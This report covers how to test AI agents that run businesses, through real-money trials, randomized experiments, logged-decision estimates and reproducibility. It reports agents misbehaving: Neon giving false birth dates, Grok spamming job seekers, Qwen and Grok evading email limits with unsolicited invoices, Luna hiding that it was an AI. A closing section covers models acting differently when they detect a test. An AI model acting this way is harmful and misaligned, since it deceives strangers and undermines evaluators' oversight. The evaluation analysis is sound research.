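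A short trial scored by profit favors agents that spend little, because costs come before the income they produce. Suppose an agent spends $300 on advertising in its first three days and wins 20 customers, each of whom brings in $10 of profit right away and another $10 every month. After three days the agent is down $100, behind an agent that did nothing. A month later it is up $100. A longer trial would capture that gain, and so would a score that included the value of the customers the agent still had at the end.

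The scores also exclude the cost of running the models. Faisal says the rules allowed no human help, but according to the same account, Astra filed 21 requests for it, and Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. Working independently, Neon also twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have. Claude refused to enter a false date.

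### Invoices for work nobody ordered

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes another trial, which had fewer rules and ended in harm to strangers. The company gave seven agents 72 hours and $300 each. Each agent also had an unlocked computer, a bank account, an email address and an account with Stripe, a payments company. Their instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

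The agents earned nothing from customers, though one agent paid itself $5. Together they spent about $360 of their money, while the model fees were about $2,800, so a profit figure without those fees would have hidden most of the cost. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

The agents also sent 2,797 emails. Grok 4.5 decided to sell rewritten CVs and collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on Hacker News, a technology forum. One recipient, who was getting the spam about three times a day, started a public thread to ask whether anyone else was getting it.

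Qwen 3.8 offered paid checks of public software projects and emailed their owners free reports. When its email providers limited or blocked its messages, it turned to Stripe, which emails invoices directly to customers, and sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate way to sell. Grok also got around its email limit this way, with invoices for $81. After complaints arrived, Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided the invoices.

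Qwen's invoices averaged $247. If one recipient had believed the bill and paid it, Qwen would have had the highest revenue of the seven. As with lies in a negotiation, the tester should count deception separately and exclude money obtained dishonestly from the score. Stopping the two runs early was clearly right, but it meant the agents didn't all have the same chance to earn or lose money.

All the companies behind these trials have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic sells the models that ran Project Vend. Andon Labs ran MMM-Bench on its own platform for autonomous companies, and Petersson has described the company's vision as automating every part of an organisation. Alarming results can also draw attention to a company, and Bottleneck Labs put the spam and fake invoices in its headline. These interests don't make the reports false, and all three companies published embarrassing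 failures. Bottleneck Labs also released the full record of what its agents did, so others can check its account.

### Protecting people outside the test

Anthropic's employees knew that an AI ran the fridge and enjoyed trying to outwit it. The job seekers on Hacker News could not choose whether to deal with an AI, and neither could some applicants at Andon Market, who gave up their time for video interviews. When one applicant asked about its camera, Luna said that it was an AI. But daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna chose not to tell candidates when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Several other evaluations in 2026 unintentionally reached outside organisations.

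Testers can reduce such harm with spending limits, consent, refunds and human review, but each of these makes the test less realistic.

A *spending limit* caps what the principal can lose. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a holiday shopping test in which the marketing agency Dentsu gave two agents access to a credit card and capped the price at $80 for toys and $150 for running shoes or kitchen appliances. The caps prevented an expensive mistake, but they also meant that the test couldn't show whether the agents would have overspent without them. A spending limit does little to protect outsiders. Qwen's invoices cost it almost nothing to send, so Bottleneck Labs would have needed to limit messages to strangers as well as money. It had reason to do so because it had seen destructive behavior in an earlier trial. MMM-Bench's ban on contacting strangers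 is a simple way to prevent most of this harm, though it rules out a sales method that many small firms use.

*Consent* lets people refuse, but those who accept know they are in a test and may treat the agent as a game, as Anthropic's staff did. People who dislike dealing with an AI will tend to refuse, so the test will underestimate how many customers a shop run by an agent would lose. In the coffee shop, a sign at the door and a till with a human cashier would let customers opt out, and the tester could count how many did.

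Refunds protect customers who pay for something that never arrives, but they don't help someone who spends an afternoon dealing with a fake invoice. They also make people more willing to buy from an unknown shop and soften the complaints that would normally follow a broken promise. If the tester pays for the refunds, the agent's profit will be overstated, so they should come out of the agent's account.

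*Human review* can stop a harmful action before it happens, but the result then reflects the decisions of both the agent and the reviewer. Suppose the coffee shop's agent proposes 40 purchases, of which 39 would gain £390 in total and one would lose £600. If the owner blocks the losing purchase, the accounts show a profit of £390, although the agent alone would have lost £210. The tester should record every action that a reviewer blocked or changed and estimate the loss it would have caused. Andon Market uses a lighter form of review, in which software compares Luna's behavior with its instructions and alerts the lab, whose staff can step in. This gives the agent more freedom but may catch a mistake only after it has affected someone. A compromise is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as dismissing an employee, signing a lease or emailing a thousand strangers.

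### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of these protections are legal requirements. Article 60 of the AI Act covers tests of certain high-risk AI systems in real conditions, outside supervised "regulatory sandboxes", before a company puts the systems on the market or into service. Annex III lists these systems, which include AI for recruiting, evaluating and dismissing workers and for judging whether people qualify for credit. An agent that only set coffee prices would normally fall outside the list, but it could be covered if it also hired and managed the baristas. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 60 and 61 apply from 2 August 2026, several months after the Stockholm café opened.

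The company has to submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision. The company also has to register the test, usually finish it within six months (which can be extended once by six more), and have qualified people oversee it. It must report serious incidents and is liable for damage the test causes. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so a worker the agent fired would need a real way to get the job back.

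To obtain consent under Article 61, the company must first give people clear information about the test's purpose and length, any inconvenience it may cause, their right to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. It must also document their consent and give them a copy. A company could manage this with a café's job applicants and staff. It is less clear how far Article 61 would protect people like the job seekers on Hacker News, who only received the emails, because the Act defines the subjects of a test as people who participate in it.

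## Controlled trials and monitored use

Andon Market lost money, but nobody knows how much a human manager would have lost in the same shop over the same months. A controlled trial can estimate this kind of figure. Suppose a chain with 40 coffee shops picks 20 at random and lets an agent set their prices, while managers keep setting them in the other 20. Some shops will have roadworks or a new rival nearby, but random selection tends to spread such events across both groups. The average profit of the managers' shops therefore shows roughly what the agent's shops would have earned on average if managers had set their prices.

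Each shop has two possible profits, Y(1) with the agent and Y(0) without it, and the tester sees only one. The average effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. If managers chose whether to use the agent, the two groups might differ from the start, perhaps because the best managers would refuse it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that random assignment lets testers attribute a difference in results to the treatment rather than to earlier differences between the groups. Chance can still make the groups unequal, so a trial should report an interval as well as an average.

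### Who makes the decision

Many AI trials test a system that advises a person, so they provide weak evidence about agents that act by themselves. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested software that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) had an AI interview job applicants in the Philippines, and human recruiters then decided whom to hire. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers customers of Alibaba's shopping site Taobao under a worker's supervision. The online sales agent in Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026) deals with shoppers directly and probably has the most freedom of these systems.

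| Trial | Who decides | What the researchers randomized | Main effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinician | 103 clinicians | Odds of treatment failure × 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Recruiter | 67,056 applications | Job offers +1.0 percentage point (0.5 to 1.6) |
| Wang and colleagues | Agent, unless the worker takes over | 647 workers | Rating of eligible chats −0.41 out of 5 (−0.64 to −0.19) |
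| Tannenbaum | Agent, within fixed rules on prices and policy | 14.8 million website visitors | Revenue per visitor +10.0% (5.1 to 14.9) |

Tannenbaum's result needs independent confirmation. He works for the company that sells the agent, and his paper came out before the period for subtracting refunds had ended.

In the Kenyan trial, the clinicians made every decision. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the software used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The researchers randomized clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the software with one patient would remember it with the next. As a result, the trial provides less information than its number of patients suggests. Each clinician saw, on average, about 91 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis. If just 1% of the variation in results came from differences between clinicians, the 9,347 patients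 would provide as much information as about 4,900 independent ones.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the software (2.2% against 2.0%), but the odds ratio of 0.77, adjusted for clinic and clinician, points to fewer failures with it. The adjustment matters because the split between groups varied widely by clinic. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the software, and at another only 90 of 675 did. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so the trial doesn't establish whether the software helped.

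Experts rated the clinicians' notes and treatment plans higher when the clinicians had the software, but patients' health didn't clearly improve. The clinicians often ignored the advice. In 1,000 cases with the most serious type of alert, experts considered about 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of the cases. The trial can't show how patients would have fared if the software had made the decisions.

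In the hiring trial, 9.73% of applicants assigned to the AI interviewer received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. After a month, 5.42% of the AI group and 4.62% of the other group were in the job. These figures include everyone assigned to each group, even though 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI and 7% had technical failures. Leaving those applicants out would have overstated the AI's performance.

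Recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, so they may have been more generous to applicants they hadn't interviewed themselves. If so, we would expect a smaller share of the people hired from the AI's group to last a month. Among those who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI's group lasted that long, compared with 57% of the other group. The interview affected who got an offer, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that these smaller groups were alike, but the difference is evidence against the idea that recruiters were more generous. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

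### An agent that answers customers

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial from early 2024 in which Alibaba randomized 5,940 new customer-service workers to test an AI assistant that only suggested replies. In August 2024, Alibaba gave 302 workers an agent that talked to customers itself, while 345 others worked without it. The agent handled only standardized problems, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats. A worker supervised each of the agent's chats and could take over.

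Wang and colleagues report that these eligible chats became 16.8% shorter. They measured the change in logarithms, so the actual reduction is about 15%. Customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points. The share of customers who came back within a week with the same problem rose by 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 5.2, so the agent may have left noticeably more problems unsolved.

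The agent finished only 35% of its chats without a person taking over. In these, ratings were 0.86 points lower than in similar chats that people handled, although customers were no more likely to come back. The researchers suggest that customers disliked the agent's way of communicating. When software detected that a customer was frustrated and called in the worker, ratings were 0.93 points lower. This second comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers picked the agent's chats in which the customer had become frustrated. They matched each one with a chat from the other group by the type of customer, worker and problem, but most of the matched customers presumably weren't frustrated, so their ratings would have been higher even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

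The agent also affected chats it took no part in. Workers with the agent switched away from their other customers less often, and those customers' ratings rose by 0.09 points (0.03 to 0.16). This small gain applied to 94% of the chats, which was enough to offset the large drop in the other 6%, so there was no clear change in ratings overall.

### When one group affects the other

If Alibaba had randomized chats instead of workers, each worker would have handled some chats with the agent and some without it. The extra attention would have improved the comparison chats and made the agent look worse than it was. This problem, in which one group's treatment affects the other group's results, is called *interference*.

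In sales, interference usually makes an agent look more effective than it is. Suppose a coffee roaster has 20 salespeople in one city who each win 50 customers a month. It gives ten of them, chosen at random, an agent that helps find customers, and those ten now win 60 each. But six of every ten extra customers would otherwise have bought from a colleague without the agent, so the other ten win only 44 each.

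The trial measures a gain of 60 − 44 = 16 customers per salesperson. But the roaster's total has risen only from 1,000 to 1,040, a gain of 4 for each salesperson with the agent. If the roaster gives the agent to everyone, it should expect roughly 4 extra customers per salesperson, because there will be no colleagues without the agent to take customers from.

Tannenbaum's trial could have this problem, since 22 of its 100 websites belong to hotels or holiday rentals. If the agent sells the last room for a weekend, a visitor in the comparison group finds the hotel full. Limited openings mattered less in the hiring trial, where recruiters offered a job to anyone above a quality bar and the client companies kept needing staff. If the number of jobs had been fixed, extra offers to one group would have meant fewer for the other. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), on experiments in online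 retail, mentions that customers who used the AI could pass on what they learned to those who didn't. That would make the measured gain too small.

One solution is to assign whole regions. If every salesperson in a city has the agent or none does, customers who switch salespeople within the city stay in the same group, but the sample is much smaller. Suppose the roaster assigns ten cities to each group, and monthly sales growth varies between cities with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the agent would have to raise monthly sales growth by about 12.5 points for the trial to detect the effect reliably. Comparing each city with its own earlier sales, or pairing similar cities before assigning them, can reduce the noise. Customers who shop in two cities can still make the comparison less accurate.

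If the business operates in only one city, the tester can switch the agent on and off for the whole city, for whole weeks in random order. This works well if the effects fade quickly, as they might for the order in which a café prepares its drinks, but badly if they carry over into the next period. Suppose the roaster sells 100 bags in a normal week. With the agent on, it sells 120, but 15 of those buyers would otherwise have come the following week, when the agent is off and it sells 85. The measured gain is 35 bags, while the true gain is 5. Longer periods help, as does ignoring the first few days after each switch. Neither would help much with the £8.60 coffee if regulars took six weeks to leave.

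### Shadow operation

Before an agent affects anyone, a company can run it in shadow mode, where the agent recommends actions on real cases but a person decides what to do. This is a cheap and safe way to find gross errors, such as a price of £86 instead of £8.60. It also tests the agent on current cases with the company's own data. The company can also score the agent's forecasts of things the decision doesn't affect, such as whether the supplier will deliver on time.

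Shadow operation, like a record of past sales, can't show how customers would have responded to a price the owner didn't charge. The agent also makes each recommendation with the customers and stock that resulted from the owner's prices, so even a year of shadow operation never tests a sequence of the agent's own decisions. Counting how often the agent agrees with the owner doesn't solve this, because an agent that agrees 95% of the time may be better or worse in the other 5%, and those are the decisions that would change if the owner handed over the job.

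People may also respond differently to the same words when they know an AI wrote them. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which chatbots sold loan renewals as well as proficient workers. Telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Attitudes have probably changed since then, but shadow operation would miss any such effect because the customer deals with a person throughout.

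### Estimating from logged decisions

Past decisions can sometimes show how a new policy would have done, provided that the old policy varied its actions. A *policy* here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write π_old(a|x) for the probability that the old policy takes action a in situation x, and π_new(a|x) for the new policy's. The tester multiplies each recorded result r by the ratio of the two and takes the average over all n cases:

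V = (1/n) Σ r × π_new(a|x)/π_old(a|x)

Each result is weighted by how much more or less often the new policy would take the action that led to it.

Suppose an online coffee shop has handled 1,000 complaints about late deliveries. The old policy chose at random between a refund (20% of the time) and a voucher (80%), and the shop recorded its profit from each customer over the next three months. The new agent would give refunds 70% of the time.

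| Action | Cases | Average profit | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 200 | £16 | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 | £11,200 |
| Voucher | 800 | £10 | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 | £3,000 |

The new policy's estimated profit is £14,200/1,000 = £14.20 per complaint, compared with £11.20 under the old one. The shop gets this estimate without trying the new policy on any customers.

Uneven weights make the estimate noisier, so these 1,000 cases give only about as much information as 390 cases that followed the new policy directly. If the old policy had given refunds 1% of the time, each refund would have a weight of 70, and one customer who brought in £200 would add £14 to the estimated average.

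The method fails if the old policy never took an action that the new one would take. Suppose the agent would split its responses evenly between vouchers and a free month's subscription, which the shop has never offered. The ratio for the subscription has a denominator of zero, and the log contains no cases to apply it to. Adding up the vouchers alone gives 800 × 0.625 × £10/1,000 = £5, which assumes that every customer given a free month brings in nothing.

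Hidden information can do more damage because nothing in the log reveals it. Suppose a person chose who got refunds and tended to pick regulars, whom she recognized by name, but the log doesn't say who is a regular. Regulars bring in £18 and other customers £8, whether they receive a refund or a voucher. If 160 of the 200 refunds and 160 of the 800 vouchers went to regulars, the averages are £16 and £10, as in the table. The calculation still gives £14.20 for the new policy, but its true profit is £11.20, the same as before, because refunds bring in no more than vouchers. To prevent this error, the shop could let a program choose at random in a small share of cases and record the probabilities it used.

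The method is harder to use with agents that take many steps. The tester has to multiply the ratios for every decision in an episode. Twenty decisions with a ratio of 1.5 each give an episode a weight of about 3,300, so a few episodes can determine the whole estimate. A language model also rarely writes the same message twice, so the method works much better for choices from a short list, such as refund or voucher, than for whole conversations.

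### Staged release

A company can release an agent in stages, starting with a small share of cases and expanding if nothing goes wrong. The first stage mainly limits harm and can't rule out rare failures. If 300 conversations pass without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none.

Each stage needs its own comparison group from the same period. If a chain gives the agent 5% of complaints in September and half of them in December, a drop in satisfaction might be due to Christmas crowds. Assigning the complaints at random within each month would avoid this. The chain should also keep a small comparison group after the full release. Alibaba gave its agent to all its workers the day after the 17-day trial ended, so the trial can't show whether customers got used to the agent or whether the workers' extra attention to their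 other chats lasted.

### Records of agents in use

Records from agents in use cover far more cases than any trial, but the users choose which tasks to delegate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes about a million actions that agents took through its public interface, along with sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

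This may be right, but the records cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People whose projects went badly probably stopped long before that, so the most experienced users are not a random group. Claude Code also originally asked for approval of every action by default, and some of the increase may come from users getting around to changing that setting. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that automated checks would replace these approvals by default on several plans. A later rise in autonomy could therefore reflect the new default rather than greater trust.

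The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, although the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In a sample of 998,481 actions through the public interface, 73% appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic often can't see whether a person reviews an action later or whether the action is part of a simulation. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most, so the records contain relatively little about agents that set prices or deal with customers.

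### People delegate the easier cases

Even a complete record of results can rank an agent above a person who is better at every kind of case. Suppose a shop receives 100 easy complaints and 100 hard ones, and its manager gives the agent mostly easy ones:

| | Easy complaints resolved | Hard complaints resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 76.5 of 90 (85%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 80.5% |
| Manager | 9 of 10 (90%) | 54 of 90 (60%) | 63% |

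The agent's overall rate is 17.5 points higher only because the manager kept the hard complaints. Comparing cases of equal difficulty would correct this, but the manager may have chosen which complaints to keep based on something the records don't contain, such as a customer's tone of voice.

Selection can also make an agent look worse than it is. In a third group of the hiring trial, applicants could choose their interviewer, and 78% chose the AI. They had lower test scores, on average, than those who chose a person, so comparing the two sets of applicants would have made the AI look worse. In another recruitment experiment, *Better Together* (2025), only about 25% of the applicants invited to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes completed it. Those who did were probably keener on the job, so the fair comparison is between everyone invited and everyone not invited. Tannenbaum's finding that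 his agent sold as well as human staff is weaker than his main result because it counts only visitors who started a conversation, and those who write to an AI may differ from those who write to a person.

The manager could avoid most of this by first marking the complaints she would be willing to delegate, then tossing a coin to decide which of them the agent gets. The two sets would be alike in everything she noticed, including what she never wrote down. The result would apply only to the kind of complaint she marked.

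## Realism, reproducibility and whether results carry over

No kind of test, even a randomized one, settles whether its result would hold in another shop or another year. Choosing the most realistic test doesn't solve this problem, because realistic tests tend to be harder to repeat and more likely to harm someone. The ratings in this table are rough, and the costs come from individual tests.

| Kind of test | Tester's control | Can others repeat the same events? | Risk of leaked answers | Who responds to the agent | Cost | Risk to outsiders |
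|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated business | High | Yes, with the same seed and version | Low until developers train on it | Written rules | $265 for one CEO-BENCH run | Very low if offline |
| Negotiation between agents | High | Partly | Low | Another model | Low | Very low if offline |
| Simulated customers | High | Partly | Low until developers train on it | A model playing a person | Under 2 cents per conversation for the customer's side | Very low if offline |
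| Backtest | Medium | Yes | High | Nobody | $2,000 for one KellyBench season | Very low if offline |
| Live forecasts | Low | No | Very low | Almost nobody | Low, but slow | Very low |
| Paid participants | Medium | No | Low | People playing a role | About $2.40 per conversation | Low with consent |
| Real business | Low | No | Very low | Customers, staff and suppliers | $1,000 per MMM-Bench business, plus model fees | High |
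| Controlled trial | Medium | No | Very low | Customers and staff | High | Medium |

More realistic tests don't always cost more. Grady and colleagues put the cost of running one KellyBench season at about $2,000 for a model like GPT-5.4. Nobody in the replayed season responds to the agent, yet running it costs twice as much as the starting money of a real business in MMM-Bench.

### Adding realism one part at a time

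Some ways of making a test more realistic reduce reproducibility much less than others. Suppose the coffee shop's owner starts with a simple simulation. Replacing invented weather with ten years of local records makes it more realistic, and anyone can still repeat a run's events exactly because the records don't change. The same is true of using real invoices, the shop's actual refund policy and the till software the agent would use. Simulating two years instead of one costs more money but doesn't make the test less reproducible.

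A test in which people play the customers can't be repeated exactly, because nobody says exactly the same thing twice. Another tester could only hire similar people and compare the averages. If real customers spend their own money, the tester also can't control the weather or what the café across the road does, and a bad decision can hurt someone. It therefore makes sense to add the records, the policy and the software before the people.

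A simulation can also look realistic in ways that don't matter. A simulated shop could have a photograph of every pastry and still be useless for testing prices if its customers ignored the prices. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge such models by the quality of the decisions they support. One of their criteria is sensitivity to interventions, which in the shop would mean that sales change when the agent changes the price.

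### Stable interfaces and uncertain worlds

Researchers disagree about how much uncertainty an agent's environment should contain. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue for deterministic environments. They want real commercial platforms, not simulations, to give agents stable and correct answers. Both work for Alibaba, which runs commercial platforms.

Their argument concerns long tasks with results that somebody can check, such as finding a supplier, comparing prices, asking about changes, negotiating, paying and confirming delivery. Websites built for people make each step less reliable by shuffling search results, personalizing rankings or listing stock that has sold out. If each step succeeds with probability δ, independently of the others, the chance that all k steps succeed is

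δᵏ

For six steps, this is 53% when δ is 0.9 and 26% when δ is 0.8. Ding and Wang therefore want platforms to answer within a stated time, return consistent results, rank them by relevance alone, and let agents check each item against an independent record. They think this is easier than building agents that can cope with any amount of noise.

In this formula, δ measures correctness, not consistency. A supplier's website that always lists a sold-out grinder as available is consistent, but its δ for that request is zero. Similarly, a badly designed test may produce the same wrong ranking whenever anyone repeats it.

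The formula assumes that the agent never retries a failed step. If the agent notices each failure and gets a second attempt, a step with δ = 0.9 succeeds 99% of the time, and all six steps succeed 94% of the time. Ding and Wang say they would retract their position if agents completed over 90% of tasks with eight or more steps on platforms that don't meet their standards. They expect a completion rate below 50% when δ is 0.9, even with generous retries. But their formula for retries gives 92% for eight steps with two attempts each. Retries help less if the same fault causes every attempt to fail, or if the agent can't undo a mistake such as paying the wrong supplier.

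Grady and colleagues want testers to move from fixed sets of tasks to complex worlds where agents have to learn from experience under uncertainty. They argue that models now do very well on clearly specified tasks in stable settings, while companies increasingly use them for long, open-ended jobs in changing conditions. An agent may be able to program a published algorithm but not revise its own plan when the plan stops working. In KellyBench, runs with full adaptation during the season lost 11% on average, and runs with none lost 70%. This supports the argument, but several of the adaptive runs were by the two strongest models, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

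The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ding and Wang want to remove errors from the information an agent receives, such as a wrong stock count, while Grady and colleagues want to keep uncertainty about events, such as who will win a match. KellyBench does both by giving the agent accurate odds on matches whose results are uncertain.

When an interface is unreliable, Ding and Wang would repair the platform, but someone who wants agents to handle a complex world could reply that coping with bad information is part of the job. A tester can settle this by looking at where the agent will work. The test should include a reliable ordering service if the coffee shop's supplier offers one to agents. But if the agent will have to use the supplier's ordinary website, testing it on a cleaner interface would make the agent look better than it is. Repairing platforms can also hurt other people.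 Ding and Wang concede that stable rankings favor established sellers, because new sellers benefit when a site varies its results.

### Sampling situations as well as agents

In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers sampled people carefully but tested them in a few artificial situations. He proposed *representative design*, in which researchers also sample situations from those where people actually use the ability being studied. To study how well people judge size, he had someone interrupt a student at irregular times during her ordinary day and ask about the objects she was looking at.

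By this standard, running 16 models in one simulated market gives a sample of models but tests only one market. Many language-model benchmarks have a similar weakness. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their test items, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

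The mix of situations can determine which agent wins. Suppose an online coffee shop compares two agents on three types of complaint:

| Complaint | Share of real complaints | Agent A resolves | Agent B resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| Wrong item | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Possible allergic reaction | 10% | 40% | 70% |

If the test contains equal numbers of each type, B wins by 77% to 65%. With the shop's actual mix, A wins by 82.5% to 79%. The owner might still prefer B, because mishandling an allergic reaction does far more harm than mishandling a late parcel.

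A random sample also contains few rare cases. If 1% of complaints involve a threat to sue, a sample of 300 will include about three. The tester can add more of these complaints, report results for each type separately, and weight each type by its real share of all complaints when calculating the average.

### Three ways to repeat a test

Someone who asks whether a result is reproducible might want to repeat the same run, repeat the same procedure with new events, or find out whether the conclusion holds in a new setting. These are possible to different degrees:

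| What someone repeats | Backtest, such as KellyBench | Live forecasts or a real business |
|---|---|---|
| The same run | The events repeat exactly, but the agent's output varies | Impossible, although others can check the records |
| The same procedure | Apply the same rules to another season | Use new questions or start new businesses |
| The conclusion in a new setting | See whether agents that fail to adapt in betting also fail to adapt in pricing | See whether the best agent in one trade or country is also the best in another |

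Testers can preserve some of what a live test loses by saving a snapshot of the pages, prices and odds the agents saw, which allows pastcasting later.

Every score also needs version numbers for the environment, the harness and the model. Claude Fable 5's CEO-BENCH score fell between versions of the paper, and without version numbers a reader could mistake that for a decline in the model.

Published action logs let others check a score or calculate a different one. With a full log from CEO-BENCH, for example, someone could add to each company's score the value of the customers it still had at the end.

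Grady and colleagues released only a few examples from their 52-point rubric to keep the test useful for longer. Withholding the rest makes it harder for developers to train models on the rubric, but outsiders also can't fully check the grading. An independent group could hold the complete rubric and regrade a sample of the runs.

An analysis plan fixed in advance prevents testers from choosing the measure after they have seen the results. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in MMM-Bench by profit, but Claude Fable 5.2 would have come first by revenue. If a tester compares two equally good agents on five unrelated measures, there is a 23% chance that at least one measure will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The plan should also fix the number of runs, the reasons for stopping a run early and the score for an agent that quits or goes bankrupt. Fixing these details in advance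 is as easy for a live test as for a simulation.

### Do rankings carry over?

The results from CEO-BENCH and the real-money trials can't show whether the agent that does best in a simulation would also do best in a real business. The leaders in CEO-BENCH were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while MMM-Bench tested later models from the same companies on quite different work. Anthropic's office shop and Andon Labs' café ran one model at a time, so they provide no ranking to compare. An adequate comparison would run the same agents, in the same harness, in both a real business and a simulation of it.

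It would also need plenty of agents and repeated runs. Three agents can finish in six different orders, so two unrelated rankings of three agents will match exactly one time in six. Noise in either test can also hide real agreement. If r is the correlation between the agents' true performance in the two settings, the correlation that a tester should expect to see is about

r × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ is the correlation between two repetitions of the simulation and R₂ is the same for the real business. If both are 0.5, even a perfect match (r = 1) will look like a correlation of 0.5. A weak correlation could therefore mean that the simulation is unrealistic or simply that the testers ran too few episodes.

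A strong correlation could also be misleading. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, model size affects benchmark scores so much that statistical estimates of separate abilities often measure size instead. If a comparison included both very small and very large models, the large ones would probably do better in both settings. The correlation would then be high even if the simulation couldn't show which of the two best agents was better, which is usually what a buyer needs to know.

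Results did not always carry over in more limited comparisons. An agent succeeded more often with most simulated customers than with real people, and training a small model to haggle made it worse at negotiating a job contract.

Changing the harness can also affect the results, as it did for two models in CEO-BENCH. Grady and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.6 into Claude Code and gave it a library of research papers, and its average result did not improve. However, they ran this version only three times, and the model's five original runs had ranged from a 45% loss to a 21% gain. With so much variation, comparing three runs with five would reliably detect only a difference of nearly 60 percentage points or more, so the experiment can't show that the harness makes no difference. A company should test a model in the harness it plans to use, and test again if it changes the model or the harness.

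Benchmark designers often don't check whether their results carry over. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the papers gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Of the papers that defined the ability they were testing, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers might dispute. Pairs of reviewers coding the same papers agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

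### When a model recognizes the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make test results unrepresentative even if the tester has sampled situations well. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 80% of simulated negotiations and 10% of real ones. Suppose also that it lies to 2% of suppliers when it suspects a test and to 10% when it doesn't. It will lie to 3.6% of suppliers in the simulation and 9.2% in real use. Running more simulated negotiations would only make the 3.6% estimate more precise.

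The error can also go the other way, because an agent that realizes its money is imaginary might take risks it would avoid with a real company's cash. In KellyBench, a model that can recall how the season ended can reasonably infer that its bets aren't real.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or from real use. The researchers then calculated the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

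In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work. The two studies used different records and questions, so the figures don't show whether recognition has improved. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in ratings of real records came from which model had written them. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's records the most like real use. A researcher who collected real records mainly from Claude could therefore get a different ranking from one who used GPT.

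These scores come from asking models directly, and a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested otherwise. Developers also count how often models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that leading models very rarely mentioned being tested when the tests measured whether they exploit flaws in a task.

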